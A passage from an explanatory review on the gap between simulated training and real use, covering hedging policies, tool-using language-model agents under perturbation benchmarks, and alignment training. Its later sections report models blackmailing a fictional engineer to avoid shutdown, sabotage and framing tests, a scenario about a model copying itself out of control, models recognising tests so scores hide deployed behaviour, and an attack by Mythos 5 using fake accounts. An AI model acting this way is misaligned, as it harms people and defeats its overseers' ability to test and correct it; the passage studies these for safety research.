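Overall, the policy's results varied less than those of the Delta-Vega hedge, at about the same trading cost. Its average loss in its worst 5 per cent of episodes was 0.97 per cent, against 1.84 per cent for Delta-Vega and 4.78 per cent for Delta. But most of the advantage came from 2020. In 2021 and 2022 the policy's results varied more than those of Delta-Vega, and in 2022 the results of the simple Delta hedge varied least.

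The policy consistently held more of the second option than the Delta-Vega hedge did, as its training model implied. In 2020 the difference was 20 per cent, which left the policy with a net position that gained when volatility rose. Some of its success that year may therefore be due to the direction of the shock. Colombi and colleagues warn that such a policy probably shares the weaknesses of the model it trained on.

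Colombi and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on a single version of the model, so their results don't show whether training on 251 versions helped. They also cite an earlier study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen, in which a policy trained on real S&P 500 data did better than one trained in simulation. They still prefer simulation because real data are scarce and cover only the regimes that have occurred.

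### The next break may lie outside the pack

The S&P 500 test contains 1,193 episodes but only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days, about four a year. Episodes from the same period share the same index movements, so the pandemic crash is one event however many options were trading at the time. Hundreds of episodes can show precisely how a policy would have done in that crash but provide very little evidence about how it would do in the next one.

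Suppose history contains five crises and the next one is a draw from the same distribution. Each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the next has a one in six chance of being worse than all the others. Including every past crisis in a scenario pack doesn't reduce that chance. If depth, length and the rise in correlations were independent, the chance that the next crisis sets a record on at least one of them would be 42 per cent. After a structural break, the next crisis may also come from a different distribution.

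A designer can make the simulated crises longer and deeper than any in the record, but has to guess by how much. The policy can also check whether current conditions resemble anything in its training data. Bendatu and Lu's program did this in March 2020 and correctly found no match, so it used the most similar days it had.

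## Language-model agents trained in varied environments

A language-model agent acts through software, so its simulated office can include a working booking system, without the errors that come from approximating physical effects such as friction. The simulation can still differ from real use, where requests contain spelling mistakes, services fail, and colleagues react to what the agent does.

### From the simulated office to the real one

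In training, the model receives a request and a list of *tools*, which are programs it may call. Each tool has a name, a description and parameters to fill in, such as the date and number of guests for a restaurant booking. The model writes a call, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model answers the user. A scoring program then gives a reward, for example by checking whether the booking exists.

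*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between training and real use by the parts of a Markov decision process. It recommends the remedies robotics already uses, including domain randomisation.

| Part | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or incomplete sensor readings | Typing errors, irrelevant text, requests in other languages |
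| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Several tools with the same name or overlapping uses |
| Transition | Physics that differs from the simulator's | Calls that time out or return incomplete data |
| Reward | A score that leaves out part of the real aim | A score that ignores delays and fees |

The parallel is inexact in places. Liu and colleagues class a call that times out as a transition problem, although it is an execution perturbation, much like a valve that sticks.

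In their main example, a user writes in Chinese, and the model understands the request and picks the right tool but fills in a parameter in Chinese. The software accepts only English, so the call fails. In figures they take from an earlier study, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent.

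Unfamiliarity with the language can't be the main cause. All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo, for which there is much less training text, than in Chinese. Perhaps a model that writes Chinese fluently is more likely to carry on in Chinese when it fills in the parameters.

Agents also succeed less often when tool descriptions are translated. In *SEATauBench* (2026), their average success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the number of languages in the tool descriptions rose from one to five. Most of the drop came with the second language, so testing with one extra language would have exposed most of the weakness.

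The language mismatch seems fairly easy to reduce. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples of correct calls, made the language substantially more consistent, and that reinforcement learning added only a little further improvement.

### Twenty-two faults in requests and tools

The most direct test of domain randomisation for these agents is *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with its benchmark. An earlier version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *When Simulation Lies*, when the benchmark was called RobustBench-TC.

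The benchmark applies 22 kinds of perturbation to 199 tasks, producing 3,522 altered ones. Zhou and colleagues matched each kind to a reported software fault or a published study. In one such fault, a user's misspelling ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze.

| Part | Kinds | What changes | Typical fall in accuracy |
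|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the request, or rewording of the request or tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | An extra tool that resembles the right one or shares its name | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | Misleading names and notes about a tool's cost or speed | About 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points |

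The "reward" label is a little misleading because these perturbations only change text that the model reads. In a typical error, the model chose a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost.

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Larger models were generally more accurate on unaltered tasks but not reliably more robust. One model, LoopTool, lost 30 points to transition errors at 8 billion weights and 40 points at 32 billion. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, so these figures may already be out of date.

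*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases and also found large declines. The models were weakest when tool output was altered. In both benchmarks, models coped poorly when something went wrong with a tool's reply.

### Training with the faults included

Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights using ToolRL, an existing training program that rewards the right tool name and parameters. They replaced ToolRL's usual set of about 4,000 clean examples with examples that contained the 16 observation, action and reward perturbations in equal shares. They left out the six transition errors because a fixed example cannot contain a tool's response to the model's own call. They trained another version on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed examples, and compared both with the public ToolRL model, which had trained only on clean examples.

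| Accuracy on | Before tool training | Clean training | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Observation faults | 59.4% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Action faults | 41.3% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Reward faults | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| Transition faults, absent from all training | 37.1% | 32.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| All altered tasks | 39.0% | 40.4% | 46.1% | 46.3% |

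Randomised training did not measurably reduce performance on unaltered tasks. On altered tasks, it brought the small model's score close to the 47.0 per cent achieved by a 14-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, and within four points of OpenAI's o4-mini. Most of the gain on familiar perturbations came from the reward faults. On action faults, randomised training gave no gain over clean training, even though the training data included six kinds of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model of this size can't tell such similar tools apart.

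They also describe a dose response, in which more perturbation in training gives smaller losses, but only the reward results follow that pattern. On transition faults, the half-perturbed version did at least as well as the fully perturbed one.

The improvement on transition faults is the most surprising result, since no version of the model had been trained on failed calls. Zhou and colleagues report that randomised training closed about 27 per cent of the gap between accuracy on unaltered tasks and accuracy after an error, from 31.5 points after clean training to 23.1. But the gap was 23.7 points before any tool training, so randomised training mostly avoided the widening that clean training caused. It also raised accuracy by about four points over the untrained model, though part of that gain could be chance.

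A separate comparison gives better evidence that robustness can transfer to kinds of fault absent from training. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on observation and action faults alone, and it scored 23.0 per cent on reward faults, compared with 18.8 per cent after clean training. When they added reward faults to a training set of the same size, the score rose to 30.3 per cent. Training on observation and action faults alone therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement seen when reward faults were included.

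The models differed in how they responded to errors. Of 1,194 tasks in which an error occurred, the clean-trained model failed 808, and in 380 of those it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. The model trained only on perturbed examples failed 702 and made no second call in 240 of them. It made 34 more wrong calls but also 106 more correct ones. Zhou and colleagues call this a more persistent retry policy. The counts don't explain why training on misspelt requests and misleading names should make a model more persistent.

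Retrying after an error could itself be a shortcut. The benchmark injects one error, at the first call, and gives full credit for a correct second call, even after an error that a real service would probably repeat, such as a refused login. In a further test, the same timeout recurred on up to three calls, and the recovery rate fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent. In real use, repeating a payment that seemed to time out could charge a customer twice. The benchmark scores only accuracy and sets no separate limit on such harms, so it can't show whether randomised training makes an agent safer.

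The paper's error bars account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, and each version appears to come from a single run. The experiment shows that the training world matters. However, Zhou and colleagues did not train many clean copies and use a stress test to pick the best, so it is unclear how much of the same gain selection could have achieved.

Faults may also occur together, like the correlated changes in a scenario pack. Liu and colleagues list testing combined faults, such as a garbled request during a slow period, among the most important open problems. In one small trial by Zhou and colleagues, adding a typing error to a misleading tool left accuracy unchanged at 6.9 per cent, but accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

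### When the simulator is a language model

Writing a program for every simulated workplace takes time, so some developers have a language model simulate the software instead. The model reads the agent's call and predicts the reply a real tool would give. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven leading models do this. Each model received the stored data, the agent's call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The benchmark checked these answers by running the code. The task was easier than ordinary simulation, in which the model must also keep track of earlier changes.

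The models were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time when a call should have left the data unchanged, but when a call should have changed the data, they got the result exactly right only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. They scored 36 to 72 per cent on calls that should have made one change, and none exceeded 4 per cent on calls that should have made five.

The reply often gave no sign of the error. Among failures involving at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. For example, if the simulator confirms a sale of shares but leaves them in the agent's account, the agent can sell them again, and training that rewards sales will encourage it to.

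Models often missed the side effects of an action, which is a particular problem for constraints. If the designer limits how much an account can be overdrawn, and the simulator fails to deduct a fee that would breach the limit, it records no violation and the Lagrange multiplier never rises. Generating hundreds of different workplaces doesn't help if the same model omits the same kind of side effect in all of them.

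The scoring was strict, since a single wrong field counted as a failure and some changes included the time of day, which no model could predict without running the code. The models ran without extended reasoning in the main comparison, and some of the groups with many changes contained only four to six cases. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task got 45.3 per cent of all cases right, against 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, but it too scored close to zero on cases with five or more changes. Where a workplace can run as ordinary code, the code still looks like a better simulator than a language model.

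### Does variety broaden good conduct?

An agent that copes well with faulty tools may still use unethical means to reach its goal. In earlier tests by Anthropic, which develops Claude, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behaviour largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Such training had worked well for models that people used mainly for chat.

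Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of text, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations: a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
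| The same kind of situation, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set is the most interesting because it differs so much from the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only discusses it, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on this set matched the result of the largest set with a twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of conduct, whereas training on near-copies of the tests improved test results without a similar improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

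Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers rather than the variety of the situations. Kutasov and colleagues also tested training on the same kind of dilemmas without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was then 19 per cent, barely below the 22 per cent without extra training.

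In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In the experiment closest to domain randomisation, the team kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools that the task didn't need and wrote more varied system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Conduct in the three test situations then improved faster during training. The paper's introduction calls the effect substantial, while its detailed account calls it small but significant. The team added the tool descriptions and the new prompts together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

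In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that its good conduct depended partly on the name, which had stayed constant in training. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model falls back on what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Varying the name during safety training would be an easy way to test that.

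These results come from one company's tests of its own models. Anthropic has used the methods in its products since Claude Opus 4.5, together with other changes, so the later models' better conduct is weak evidence for any single method. The controlled comparisons are more informative, and suggest good conduct can generalise well beyond the training situations if the training also includes the reasons for it.

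### Training that may teach a model to spot tests

The LessWrong forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes going further and training models on the decisions that would matter most if they became very powerful. In one scenario, a user argues that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could steer the people around it towards a world that nearly everybody would prefer. Training would vary both the decisions and the incidental details, such as context and length.

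The post compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, but may fail on one with two or six. Likewise, a model trained as a chatbot has seen nothing close to a decision about escaping control. The post also describes how the method could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards one goal and a few scenarios teach it to profess another, a model that reasons well may conclude that those scenarios were wrong.

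One reader objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried this already with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that the model trained on situations like the tests, but don't report how this affected its ability to recognise tests. The objection also applies more to narrow training than to broad training, because thousands of scenarios with the same structure could teach a model what a test looks like, while more varied ones might make the pattern harder to learn.

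A stress test measures how a model will behave in deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of cases in deployment and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 10 per cent. If further training teaches it to recognise 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent while its behaviour in deployment stays the same. Training that cut misbehaviour in deployment from 20 to 2 per cent, and left recognition at half, would also give a measured rate of 1 per cent.

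A designer who tests models after training and selects by such a score will favour the models that recognise tests best. Variation during training has a similar weakness, because every simulated scenario may share some sign that it is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient piece of evidence. If that sign never varies, like the coin's position in CoinRun, a model that behaves well only when it sees the sign would do well in every training and held-out scenario. Building scenarios from records of real work might remove the sign, at least for ordinary tasks.

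In an October 2026 analysis of an attack by Claude Mythos 5 during a test, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test.

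A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad conduct as evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

### Work that involves other people

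Timothy Lee argued in the newsletter Understanding AI in November 2026 that the sim-to-real gap will slow the automation of office work. Robots can learn to walk in simulation because the floor doesn't react to them, but simulating a hammer means reproducing every force between the tool and the hand. Lee thinks programming and mathematics, like walking, can be learned in simulation, because programming languages have exact rules and a computer can check proofs written in the language Lean. Most other professions depend on clients, colleagues and opponents, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate.

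Lee does not think high benchmark scores settle the matter. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the best score rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year. But in a GDPval task, the model receives some documents and produces another, with nobody to persuade or question. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also uses GDPval as an example of why complex benchmarks are a flawed way to predict automation.

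Mercor (2025), a company with a commercial interest in training data, had earlier taken the opposite view. It acknowledged a sim-to-real gap in existing benchmarks but expected experts to turn more and more of their work into training environments. Teaching a model to file taxes would then be a single fixed cost instead of one that every taxpayer pays each year. As an argument against Lee, this is most convincing for work whose result a program can check, and less convincing for negotiation, where the other side adapts.

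Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* suggests other reasons for slow automation. Models are much better in some fields than others, they are not reliable enough, and the tasks in real jobs are so tightly linked that it is hard to hand over just one. Better simulation might improve reliability, but it would not separate the tasks.

The trials of OpenAI's robot hand and MolmoBot showed that a simulator needn't always be accurate to be useful, which weakens Lee's argument. A designer could similarly train an agent with many simulated clients, some impatient, some confused and some dishonest, without modelling any real client exactly. But the range has to include the reactions that matter, and people may react in ways that no simulated client does, particularly once they know they are dealing with an agent. A fair test would be to train one agent with a single type of simulated client and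 another with many, then compare how they perform with real clients.
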